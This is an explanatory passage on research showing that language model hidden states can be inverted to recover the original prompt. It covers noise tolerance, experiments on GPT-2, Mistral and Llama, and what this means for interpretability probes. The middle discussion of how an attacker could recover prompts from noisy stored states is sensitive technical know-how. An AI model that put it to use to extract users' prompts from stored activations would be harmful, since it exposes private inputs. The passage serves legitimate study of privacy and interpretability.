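The paper proves that SipIt still succeeds with any kind of noise if the error in each state is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. In the example with a, b and c, neighbouring candidates are 1 apart, so an observed state of 2.4 at the first position would still indicate b. The researchers extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens in GPT-2 Small. The smallest distance between the resulting states averaged 1.85 in the first layer and 4.64 in the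 last. Testing all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give smaller distances.

A distance of 1.85 guarantees recovery for errors up to about 0.9 in length, or about 0.03 for each of the state's 768 numbers. But this limit assumes the worst case, in which the error points directly from one candidate towards another. Random noise spreads over all 768 dimensions. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per number, its total length is about 8, but its component along the line between any two candidates is typically about 0.3. An attacker who tests the whole vocabulary and picks the nearest state could therefore often succeed despite much more noise than the theorem allows. Enough noise to protect stored states may also make them less useful to the model, a trade-off that Słowikowski and Majewski left for later work to test.

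### Information that the model does not use

If a hidden state identifies the whole prompt, it determines every property of the prompt, such as its language, its topic and whether it has an even number of letters. Being able to recover a property from the state is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses that property.

Suppose one layer outputs x1 + 0.001·x2, where both inputs are digits, and the next layer only checks whether this number is above 4.5. An output of 7.003 shows that x1 is 7 and x2 is 3. But x2 can never change the result of the check, so the network does not use it.

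Morris and colleagues observed something similar in a real language model. They took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities for the original and altered texts at later positions. Far from the replaced word, the two distributions were almost the same as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mostly on the likely tokens. But when stored with 16 bits per number, the probabilities still differed in many of their bits. Information about the original word remained mainly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

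In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", but the two closest final states were 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 apart in Llama. The states contained information about the passages that did not affect that prediction. Some of this information might affect later words, which the test did not examine.

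Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe (a small model trained to predict some property from the activations) fails, missing information cannot be the reason. This is right in principle, but the property may be in a form that later layers cannot extract any better than the probe can. A successful probe may also rely on differences too small to affect the output. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers still have to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. The theorem also means that InversionView, applied to a full final state with a tolerance of zero, could return only the original prompt, so its samples are informative only because it ignores small differences.
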